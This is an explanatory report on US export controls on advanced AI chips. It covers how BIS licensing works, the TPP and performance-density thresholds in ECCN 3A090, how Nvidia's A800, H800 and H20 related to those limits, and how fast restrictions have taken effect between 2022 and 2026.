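# US export controls on advanced AI chips and how quickly they can be imposed or reversed

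## Export licenses, the agency that issues them and why AI chips are controlled

US export controls on advanced AI chips require sellers to get a government license before they send the most powerful chips, or servers containing them, to China and some other destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, writes these rules and issues the licenses. It introduced the first of these controls in October 2022 and has changed them many times since, both tightening and loosening them.

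BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022), the act lets the executive branch control exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, without declaring an emergency. Other laws cover weapons and nuclear materials. Under ECRA, BIS may list controlled items, require licenses to export them, and skip the public comment period that most federal agencies must allow. The act leaves BIS to decide which chips need a license and how strictly officials should judge applications. BIS sets these and its other export rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it can amend.

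### One sale, step by step

Suppose a company in Texas wants to sell AI servers to a data-center operator in Malaysia. The seller first checks how the EAR classify the servers. Each entry on the EAR's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and the servers that hold them fall under 4A090. Whether a chip counts as advanced depends on measures of its computing performance. A product that the EAR cover but the list does not name is labeled EAR99 and can go to most buyers without a license.

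The seller of a listed item does not always need a license. BIS gives each entry on the list one or more reasons for control, and the Country Chart, which BIS's *Control Policy* explains, links those reasons to destinations. For AI chips the reason is "regional stability", and the regulation itself specifies the destinations, which changed on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a license for three groups of countries that BIS treats as sensitive, including Country Group D:5, which consists of the destinations under a US arms embargo, China among them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips would pass through them to forbidden buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also names the United Arab Emirates, with an exception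 for preapproved entities. The Texas company therefore needs a license, unless the Malaysian operator belongs to a US company and the seller files the necessary reports. If the operator were a German company in Germany, the destination would not trigger a license requirement.

Whether a sale needs a license also depends on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that it considers involved, or likely to become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and sellers typically need a license to send them anything subject to the EAR. For AI chips, sellers also need a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer itself is located. The controls therefore cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany, though not a German-owned company there. BIS introduced this requirement in November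 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*.

The last check is what the buyer will do with the servers. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a seller to get a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will use the chips to supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Even the German company in Germany would need scrutiny if it planned to rent most of its machines to a Chinese AI developer.

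These checks correspond to the three kinds of control in the EAR: by item (and destination), by end user and by end use. One sale can trigger all three. Each has different gaps, which helps explain why BIS keeps adding one on top of another. A control by item covers every buyer in a country but applies only above a technical threshold, and companies can design products that fall just below it. A control by end user covers only the parties BIS has listed. In November 2020 the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, which was on the Entity List, sold its phone business Honor to a consortium tied to the Chinese government; BIS never listed Honor, which went back to dealing with US suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A control by end use can catch conduct that the other two miss, but it depends heavily on what the seller knows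 or can find out about its customer's plans.

### Who decides on an application

The Texas company now applies to BIS, which considers the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party to the transaction and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review any application. Energy looks mainly at nuclear proliferation, while State considers a wider range of issues, including regional stability, which is the basis for BIS's controls on AI chips. The regulations give BIS 90 calendar days to get the application resolved or referred to the President.

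If the departments disagree, the case can go up to the Operating Committee, an interagency body that BIS chairs. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress look at the committee's voting structure and how much the chair's position affects outcomes. BIS can approve an application, often with conditions, or deny it. It can also return the application without action, which leaves the seller with no license and no formal refusal.

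Other parts of the government sometimes write the policy that BIS administers. When it released the remote-access rule, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's staff for security policy, had directed and written the rule.

### Why a license requirement is not a ban

Officials judge each application under a license review policy, a standard that BIS states in advance for a given item and destination. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a license unless the reviewers find a reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, BIS states no preference for either outcome. Under a presumption of denial, approval is hard to get, but BIS clarified in 2023 that applications can still be considered individually and approved. Some goods face a policy of denial, not just a presumption.

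Two factories in the same Chinese city can face opposite licensing policies for the same product. Exporting high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, to either factory requires a license. According to the June 2026 version of the regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Regional stability*, BIS presumes approval if the factory's owner is headquartered outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but presumes denial if the factory is Chinese-owned.

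A change of review policy can therefore matter as much as a change in the list of controlled goods. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, on certain conditions. One condition caps a product's total shipments to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers, and another requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the goods before export. The chips still needed a license, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because a presumption of denial discourages some companies from applying and so stops some sales before any official reviews them.

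Figures from 2020 show how permissive a licensing system can be. The United States exported $124.6 billion in goods to China that year. The Congressional Research Service calculated that about $22.6 billion of this involved technology on the control list, and that $22.1 billion of that was exported without a license. BIS also reviewed license applications worth $112 billion for software and technology exports to China that year, and denied only a small share. The Congressional Research Service puts that share at 2.2 percent, but the amount it gives alongside, $471 million, is less than half of one percent of the total.

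BIS has licensed large sales even to companies on the Entity List. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it approved 113 licenses for sales to Huawei, worth $61.4 billion, and 188 for sales to SMIC, a leading Chinese chip manufacturer, worth $41.9 billion. Huawei was on the list throughout that period, and BIS added SMIC in December 2020. These numbers all predate the AI chip controls and reflect looser review policies, so they are a poor guide to the odds of approval for an AI chip today. They do show that knowing a sale requires a license is little help in predicting whether it will go ahead.

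### Why chips can be controlled at all

Training a large AI model takes so many calculations that developers run thousands of specialized processors in parallel for weeks or months. Most of these are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first designed for images but also suit this kind of arithmetic. A developer with too few of them has to train smaller models or train more slowly. Chips are also physical goods that can be counted and that pass through customs, whereas a finished model is a file. A cluster large enough for frontier work fills a building and needs a great deal of electricity. In January 2025, BIS did write a control on the files of the most advanced closed models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide chip licensing, but it never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

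The supply chain gives the US government its leverage. Two US companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the AI chips at the center of most disputes over the controls. Both outsource manufacturing, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix are leading makers of high-bandwidth memory. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought this memory under control in December 2024. Chip designers rely on specialized software from a few suppliers, including the US companies Synopsys and Cadence.

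Chip factories rely on equipment makers, most of them in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on a chip. Because factories in Taiwan or South Korea use US tools and software, BIS can also apply its rules to chips made abroad, under its foreign direct product rule.

This leverage has limits. The United States had to negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their equipment controls closer to its own, and differences remain. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML still expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. Direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021 and had fallen only to $4.2 billion by 2024, according to the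 Congressional Research Service, whose count excludes sales through third countries. A control also becomes less effective once a comparable product is on sale elsewhere, so ECRA calls on officials to consider foreign availability, including whether the foreign product is of comparable quality.

### What the controls are meant to achieve

The declared aims are military and competitive. BIS described the rules of October 2022 and October 2023 as a way to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, and to make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". US officials point to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which commercial technology is meant to serve the armed forces, and which makes it hard to tell a civilian buyer from a military one. In the remote-access rule BIS gave a longer list of dangers, from weapons of mass destruction to cyber-espionage and disinformation.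 (The rule refers to "Super Intelligence" where earlier ones had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.)

The second aim is to keep the United States ahead in AI and chipmaking while slowing China's progress. People who share this aim disagree about whether strict controls serve it. Supporters argue that US chips would fill a gap that Chinese manufacturers cannot yet fill. Opponents answer that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on US suppliers, and that a ban gives China a reason to build its own industry. China adopted a national plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, which somewhat weakens the last argument. The controls cannot have started the effort, though they may have sped it up.

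BIS has cited the need for US technological superiority both when tightening controls and when loosening them, including when it relaxed the review policy for the H200 in January 2026. An administration can therefore loosen the controls without giving up the goal of staying ahead.

### Controls before 2022

The United States began restricting exports of computing power during the Cold War, when it and its allies limited sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc and China through a joint committee known as CoCom. From the 1990s, US officials relaxed many controls on trade with China as the technology became widely available. In 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List for its part in supercomputing programs and related nuclear activities, and the government refused Intel a license to supply processors for an upgrade of the university's supercomputer,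 Tianhe-2. Congress passed ECRA in 2018. The first Trump administration then worked mostly through the Entity List, especially against Huawei, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions on Huawei to chips that foreign factories made for the company with US technology.

### Main steps, October 2022 to December 2026

The entries up to September 2025 draw mainly on the Congressional Research Service and the filings it cites.

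- 7 October 2022: BIS issues the first controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- January 2023: BIS extends the controls to Macau.
- 17 October 2023: BIS tightens the chip controls and adds Nvidia's A800 and H800.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and puts 140 more organizations on the Entity List.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- April 2025: BIS requires a license for Nvidia's H20 chip.
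- 13 May 2025: BIS announces the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- May 2025: BIS requires licenses for sales of chip-design software to China.
- July 2025: BIS lifts the requirement for chip-design software.
- August 2025: BIS approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, with 15 percent of proceeds due to the US government.
- September 2025: BIS revokes the standing authorizations of Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China, effective 31 December.
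- 15 January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and its equivalents to case-by-case review.
- By June 2026: BIS issues guidance on chip exports to overseas units of Chinese companies.
- 19 November 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.
- December 2026: Congressional leaders clear three chip bills for the annual defense act, which Congress has yet to pass.

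## How the rules decide which chips need a license

BIS controls AI chips by numerical limits, set in ECCN 3A090, rather than by name. A chip that reaches those limits needs a license for the controlled destinations. BIS has changed what it measures as much as it has changed the limits. It began in 2022 with computing power and the speed of links between chips, replaced link speed with a measure based on chip area in 2023, and later added tests of memory.

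### The October 2022 test

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) placed a chip in 3A090 only if it met two conditions. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions across all its connections but excluding traffic to volatile memory, the working memory a processor uses while running. It also had to score 4,800 or more for computing power. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 TOPS on 8-bit numbers or 300 TOPS on 16-bit numbers.

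The rules multiply a chip's speed by bit length because AI chips typically run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. Otherwise, the same chip would score twice as high at 8 bits as at 16. Link speed matters because slow links leave the thousands of chips training a large model idle while they wait for each other's results.

The limits fell at or just below the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's main data-center chip at the time. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The A100's successor, the H100, scores 15,832 and has links that carry 900 gigabytes per second.

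Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could take a product out of 3A090 by reducing only its link speed. The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 fell outside the rule even though it had more than three times the threshold for computing power. Developers could make up for some of the lost link speed by arranging their calculations so that the chips exchanged less data. A year later, BIS (2023) wrote that some chips outside the control offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

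### The October 2023 test

BIS responded by taking link speed out of 3A090. (It told one commenter that it was keeping this measure, but the regulatory text contains no such condition.) The new test uses total processing performance, or TPP, and performance density:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

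MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, which is the main calculation in AI work. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers conventionally count each of these calculations as two operations. The TOPS or teraflops figure on a data sheet already includes the 2, so a seller can simply multiply that figure by the bit length.

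The rules standardize how TPP is calculated. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. BIS's 2022 rule also counted the output, so read literally, it could have doubled the score of a chip that multiplied 16-bit numbers and stored a 32-bit result. Sellers must also use the chip's speed for "dense" calculations. Nvidia's advertised figures are often twice as high because they assume the chip can skip some of the zeros in the data.

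The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Its applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced manufacturing. The 2023 thresholds were:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to less than 4,800 | 1.6 to less than 5.92 |
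| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to less than 5.92 |

3A090 covers any chip that fits at least one row. The first row brought the A800 and H800 under the controls regardless of their link speed. The lower entry, 3A090.b, covers chips that BIS thought a buyer with enough resources could still use to train large models. BIS created an exception that let sellers ship eligible data-center chips in that entry without a license if they notified BIS in advance.

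Performance density limits an obvious workaround, buying more but smaller chips. If a manufacturer split an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would stay at about 6.0 and the second row of the table would still apply. Splitting the A100 into four would work, because each chip would have a TPP of only 1,248, too low for the second row, but the buyer would have to connect all four to replace one A100.

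BIS excluded chips from 3A090 if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800, because it wanted to avoid controlling more and more consumer products as they improved. Excluded chips can still be covered by a lower entry, 3A991, which includes chips capable of as little as 8 TOPS but applies to far fewer destinations.

A server is controlled if it contains a controlled chip. One commenter asked BIS to exempt computers with only one 3A090 chip, but BIS refused because the exemption would let companies avoid the control by installing the chip in a larger product.

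### The formula applied to Nvidia's chips

For the A100, the calculation is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Its 8-bit speed gives the same result, because it performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, an article from a data-center services company, gives it the same 989.5 trillion operations and therefore the same TPP. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs only 148 trillion, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368.

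The table uses Nvidia's specifications for the versions that go into large servers and, for the A100, the 80-gigabyte model. Link and memory speeds are in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Links between chips | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
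| H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H20 narrowly avoids 3A090.b. At its density of 2.9, it would be covered if its TPP were 2,400, but its TPP is 32 points lower. 3A090.b also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, which the H20 exceeds, but only if their density is at least 3.2. The H20's large die keeps its density below that threshold. If Nvidia had delivered the same performance on a die of 740 square millimeters or less, the chip would have needed a license or the notification exception. Nvidia thus benefited under the density rule from a rather wasteful design, with a die as large as the H100's and about 15 percent of its computing power.

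The 2023 test did not count link speed or memory speed, so Nvidia could keep both high in the H20. The chip's links run at 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the speed of the H800's, and its memory is faster than the H100's.

Fast memory makes the H20 useful for inference, which means running a finished model. A language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that much about 57 times a second, and the H100 about 48 times. With a single user and no other delays, the H20 could therefore generate text about a fifth faster than the H100, even though the H100 has more than six times the H20's TPP.

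That advantage shrinks as the chip serves more users, because an operator can serve many people with each reading of the parameters, and the chip then does more arithmetic for every gigabyte it reads. Processing a long question also takes a lot of computing power before the first word of the answer appears. The H20 was a poor substitute for an H100 in training and some inference, but it was much better at generating text than its TPP suggested.

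### Controls on memory

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory itself to 3A090, as paragraph c. BIS's reason was that advanced AI models and supercomputers need the memory's capacity and bandwidth. The memory consists of stacked chips, and the control applies when its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the stack.

The 2023 thresholds applied to processors, so they did not stop a Chinese company from designing its own processor and buying the memory abroad. BIS regarded domestic production as another way for China to get advanced chips, and most of the rule dealt with chipmaking equipment. Memory was a good target for controls because a few companies outside China dominated the supply.

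The new paragraph covered memory sold separately but not memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia's H20, which carries 96 gigabytes of it, needed no license until April 2025. For those few months, Chinese buyers could get the memory more easily in an H20 than on its own.

### The January 2026 ceilings

When BIS relaxed its review policy in January 2026, it limited case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the main type of working memory, and the total includes high-bandwidth memory and memory outside the chip's package. Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X is much closer to them, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000, according to Introl. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000.

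These ceilings affect only how officials review an application and did not change 3A090. A chip over either ceiling still faces a presumption of denial for China. In 2022 Nvidia could avoid the license requirement by lowering one specification, but a seller seeking case-by-case review must keep both specifications within the ceilings.

BIS also tried to stop companies from designing chips around the new limits. All bandwidth between the processor and DRAM must count as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so a company cannot exclude some of it by classifying it differently. Applicants must report interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, and explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. An independent laboratory must now test samples from each shipment, whereas under the earlier rules BIS accepted the highest performance claimed in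 the manufacturer's own literature.

The shipment cap may be the most effective of these precautions. Because the cap depends on US sales of the same product, a chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have a quota of zero. According to BIS's summary of the rule, the policy also applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule was published. These conditions make it much harder for a company that wants case-by-case review to repeat what Nvidia did in 2022 and 2023.

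### What happens to a fixed limit over time

Even without any redesign, a fixed limit covers more products each year as hardware improves. The A100 only just exceeded a TPP of 4,800 in 2022, while the H100 has more than three times that TPP and the B200 more than seven times. Regulators can keep the limit and gradually control chips that have become ordinary, or raise it and let the targeted country buy better chips every few years.

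During the 1990s the US government controlled exports of whole computers and mostly raised its limits. It used a measure called composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, sellers could ship computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China, Russia and several dozen other countries without a license. The Clinton administration raised that limit to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000 and 85,000 in January 2001. The Bush administration raised it to 190,000 in 2002, 27 times the 1996 limit. Ordinary business servers kept reaching the old limits, and companies could match a large computer by connecting small ones.

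According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), an interagency group concluded that the MTOPS formula could no longer keep up with advances in computer design. It gave similar scores to off-the-shelf machines built from cheap microprocessors and to specialized supercomputers that mattered more for national security. The government replaced it with "adjusted peak performance", which is based on calculations with numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind used in much scientific work.

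BIS raised the new limit as well, after a 2015 meeting of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates such controls, in a rule headed *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*. A commenter on the 2022 chip rule gave the limit as 29 weighted teraflops, and in the text of the October 2023 rule it was already 70. Modern AI chips do most of their work with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which this measure ignores. Lowering the existing limit for computers would therefore not have been enough, and BIS needed a measure like TPP.

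The AI chip controls began with a different aim. A commenter on the 2022 rule quoted Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, who had rejected the earlier "sliding scale" of staying a couple of generations ahead in favor of "as large a lead as possible". Raising a limit as the market advances suits a policy of keeping a steady lead, but seeking the largest possible lead gives regulators a reason to hold the limit as US hardware improves, even as the control becomes more expensive for sellers. BIS said in 2023 that it would review the controls regularly and might need to reevaluate their technical parameters.

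In January 2026, the Commerce Department kept the license requirement at the old thresholds but made approval possible for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of up to about four times the 4,800 threshold. Officials can still refuse an application to export the H200 without writing another rule. They had less discretion after the threshold increases of the 1990s, which removed the license requirement altogether for computers below the new thresholds.

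### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

The thresholds are clearly arbitrary in one sense. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 is not importantly different from one with a TPP of 2,399, and neither score shows whether a buyer will use the chip to model missiles or recommend videos. Commenters on the 2022 rule also complained that the industry had no consistent definition of "operations", so two engineers could calculate different scores for the same chip. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and rewrote it.

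The case for a numerical limit is mostly practical. A seller can classify a chip from its data sheet, without knowing what the customer intends or waiting for an official's decision. The 2023 rule required exporters to state on the commercial invoice whether a chip fell under 3A090.a or 3A090.b, so that foreign recipients would also know its classification. The 2022 controls started to apply across the whole industry within days, which would hardly have been possible if they had depended on judgments about each buyer.

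The government can also reuse an existing measure. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a 25 percent tariff, introduced in 2026, on certain imported chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth within a set range. The H200's TPP falls within the tariff's TPP range, so the government did not need a new definition to tax chips it had just made easier to export.

The limits are easier to fault for what they measure than for where they are set, since any other number would be open to the same objection. The 2022 rule was wrong to rely on link speed, and the 2023 test overlooked the memory bandwidth that made the H20 valuable. A clear limit also helps the companies it restricts, because they know exactly what to change to stay under it. Nvidia was offering the A800 in November 2022, about a month after the first rule, and BIS did not control it until October 2023.

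## How a restriction can take effect within days

BIS took a year to restrict the A800, but once it announced the rule on 17 October 2023, Nvidia had six days before it needed a license to export the chip. In other cases, restrictions took effect the day they were announced. BIS can act this quickly because Congress exempted export controls from most of the rulemaking procedure that other federal agencies must follow.

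### The exemption from ordinary rulemaking

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments, considers them, publishes a final rule and then waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. This often takes more than a year for a complicated rule. Companies that object can then ask a court to overturn the rule, for example because the agency skipped a step or gave poor reasons.

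Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, exempts export controls from section 553 of title 5, which requires agencies to give notice, take comments and wait 30 days before a rule takes effect. It also exempts them from sections 701 to 706, which let people challenge agency decisions in court. A chip company therefore cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to sue the Bureau of Industry and Security for failing to take comments or for acting on weak evidence, though it can still bring constitutional claims.

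The Administrative Procedure Act has its own exceptions for foreign affairs and for cases where an agency has good cause to hurry. Without ECRA, BIS might still have been able to use them for chip controls, but it would have had to defend that choice if a company sued.

ECRA still requires some procedure. The executive branch must tell two congressional committees about planned changes to the EAR and explain them, although the act sets no minimum notice period. A separate section calls for public notice and comment when the government identifies "emerging and foundational technologies" for control, but BIS did not use that process for the AI chip controls.

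Some companies thought BIS was abandoning a long-standing practice of consulting industry before issuing rules. BIS rejected that view in its October 2023 rule. It wrote that most of the proposed rules companies remembered came from an earlier reform, which moved goods from the State Department's control system to BIS's own. Those rules weren't urgent because the goods stayed under control while the public commented. Before that reform, BIS had issued the vast majority of its rules without proposing them first.

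### Letters to individual companies

BIS can impose a restriction fastest by sending a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that a specified export now needs a license. The legal basis for these letters is part 744 of the EAR, which controls exports by end use and end user. Several of its sections let BIS notify a company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk of a particular misuse, such as use by a foreign military.

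Officials first have to identify the goods, the destination and the risk. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration at BIS, or someone acting at that official's direction, must then notify the company. The notice can be oral if BIS follows it with a written one within two working days. As soon as the company is informed, it cannot legally ship the goods without a license, unless the notice gives a later date.

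A letter can cover goods that are not on the Commerce Control List. It binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor can keep selling a similar product until it gets its own letter or BIS issues a general rule. BIS does not normally publish these letters. The public usually learns of one when a listed company decides its investors need to know and reports it to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

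According to Nvidia's filing, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*, the US government told the company on Friday 26 August 2022 that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia. The requirement also covered servers containing these chips. A longer quotation in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* shows that it extended to future Nvidia chips that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Six weeks later, BIS wrote the same two performance measures into ECCN 3A090.

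Nvidia disclosed the letter on 31 August, five days after it took effect. The company said its forecast for the current quarter included about $400 million in potential sales to China that the requirement might affect. It expected to lose these sales only if customers refused its alternative products or the government delayed or denied licenses. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $5.93 billion, according to its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*, so the sales at risk were equal to about 7 percent of the total. Its data-center revenue rose 1 percent from the previous quarter despite weak demand in China.

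The letter also disrupted Nvidia's own work. The company warned that it might not finish developing the H100 on time and might have to move some operations out of China. On 1 September, one day after the disclosure and six days after the letter, Nvidia reported that the government had granted several exceptions. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) lists them:

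- Nvidia could make the exports and transfers it needed to continue developing the H100.
- It could make the exports it needed to support US customers of the A100 until 1 March 2023.
- It could fill orders and handle logistics for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023.

Chinese customers still needed licenses. The exceptions all protected Nvidia's product development, US customers or supply chain, which suggests that officials had not fully worked out how much of the company's ordinary business passed through China.

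AMD received a similar notice. A spokesman said that the requirement stopped shipments of its MI250 chip to China but probably did not affect the older MI100, according to Reuters' *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022). AMD expected no material effect on its business. It sold few such chips at the time, and most went into supercomputers in the United States and Europe, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. GPU Export Restrictions Hit AMD, China's Tech Giants* reported.

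BIS has used such letters since, including in April 2025 for Nvidia's H20 and in May 2025 for chip-design software.

### Rules that take effect before the public comments

Letters are impractical for restricting a whole industry, because BIS would have to write to every seller. BIS instead issues an interim final rule, which has full legal force before the public has commented. It accepts comments afterwards and can amend the rule in response.

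BIS released its first AI chip rule on Friday 7 October 2022, but the Federal Register, the government's official journal, did not publish it until 13 October. Some of the restrictions were already in force by then, because a federal rule can bind people once the government has filed it with the Federal Register's office and made it available for public inspection. A law-firm alert on JD Supra gives three effective dates:

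- On 7 October, BIS began requiring licenses for certain chipmaking equipment and for any goods under the EAR that the seller knew would go into making advanced chips at Chinese factories.
- On 12 October, US citizens, residents and companies began to need a license to support advanced chip production in China, even when the goods involved were not subject to the EAR.
- On 21 October, the controls on AI chips and supercomputers took effect, along with new foreign direct product rules, which applied them to chips made abroad.

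Controlling equipment before AI chips makes sense if BIS was mainly worried about stockpiling. In a written briefing, BIS (2022) described the equipment it controlled on the first day as essential for high-end chip production and available only from the United States. A factory that bought such a machine during a grace period could use it for years. BIS could wait two more weeks to control the chips partly because its letters had restricted the main suppliers, Nvidia and AMD, since August.

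BIS chose a longer delay for the October 2023 rule. It released the rule on 17 October, the Federal Register published it on 25 October, and most of it was due to take effect on 17 November. On the day of release, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule would cover seven of its products, including the RTX 4090 gaming card, and would apply 30 days after publication.

On 23 October 2023, the US government told Nvidia that the license requirement was effective immediately for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more that were designed or marketed for data centers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The notice covered the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, but not the RTX 4090. The A100 and H100 had already needed a license for China for more than a year, so the notice mostly affected sales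 there of the A800, H800 and L40S.

Nvidia had to comply with part of the rule two days before the Federal Register published it. The published version still gave 17 November as the effective date, so a reader relying on it would not have known that the new requirement already applied to the largest supplier.

The grace period had given Nvidia a reason to ship quickly. Fortune (2023), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had been pushing to deliver some 2024 orders before the mid-November deadline, and that the rules could force it to cancel orders worth $5 billion. Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported that Nvidia nevertheless told investors it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results, because worldwide demand was so strong. Both accounts can be true if Nvidia could sell the same scarce chips to customers elsewhere,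 or use the same manufacturing capacity to supply them.

### Additions to the Entity List

BIS can also restrict exports to a particular buyer by putting it on the Entity List. The End-User Review Committee makes this decision. Commerce chairs the committee, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State also vote. The committee can add an organization by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. BIS then announces the addition in a rule, which usually takes effect immediately, without a prior public comment period.

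BIS can use this tool without defining a new technical threshold, although officials still have to gather evidence about the organization. Unlike a letter, an addition binds every seller, but only for sales involving the listed organization. BIS often makes additions alongside a general rule. In October 2023, it added 13 Chinese organizations involved in developing advanced chips at about the same time as it changed the chip thresholds. In December 2024, it announced 140 additions on the same day as its controls on high-bandwidth memory.

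### How long each restriction took

The table shows the number of days from the announcement, or from the notice to the company, until the restriction took legal effect. The October 2022 rule took effect in three stages, which the table lists separately.

| Restriction | Announced or notified | Published in the Federal Register | Legal effect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Nvidia on the A100 and H100 | 26 Aug 2022 | Not published | 26 Aug 2022 | 0 |
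| October 2022 rule: equipment and chip factories | 7 Oct 2022 | 13 Oct 2022 | 7 Oct 2022 | 0 |
| October 2022 rule: support by US persons | 7 Oct 2022 | 13 Oct 2022 | 12 Oct 2022 | 5 |
| October 2022 rule: AI chips and supercomputers | 7 Oct 2022 | 13 Oct 2022 | 21 Oct 2022 | 14 |
| October 2023 rule: most provisions | 17 Oct 2023 | 25 Oct 2023 | 17 Nov 2023 | 31 |
| Notice to Nvidia under the October 2023 rule | 23 Oct 2023 | Not published | 23 Oct 2023 | 0 |
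| 140 additions to the Entity List | 2 Dec 2024 | 5 Dec 2024 | 2 Dec 2024 | 0 |
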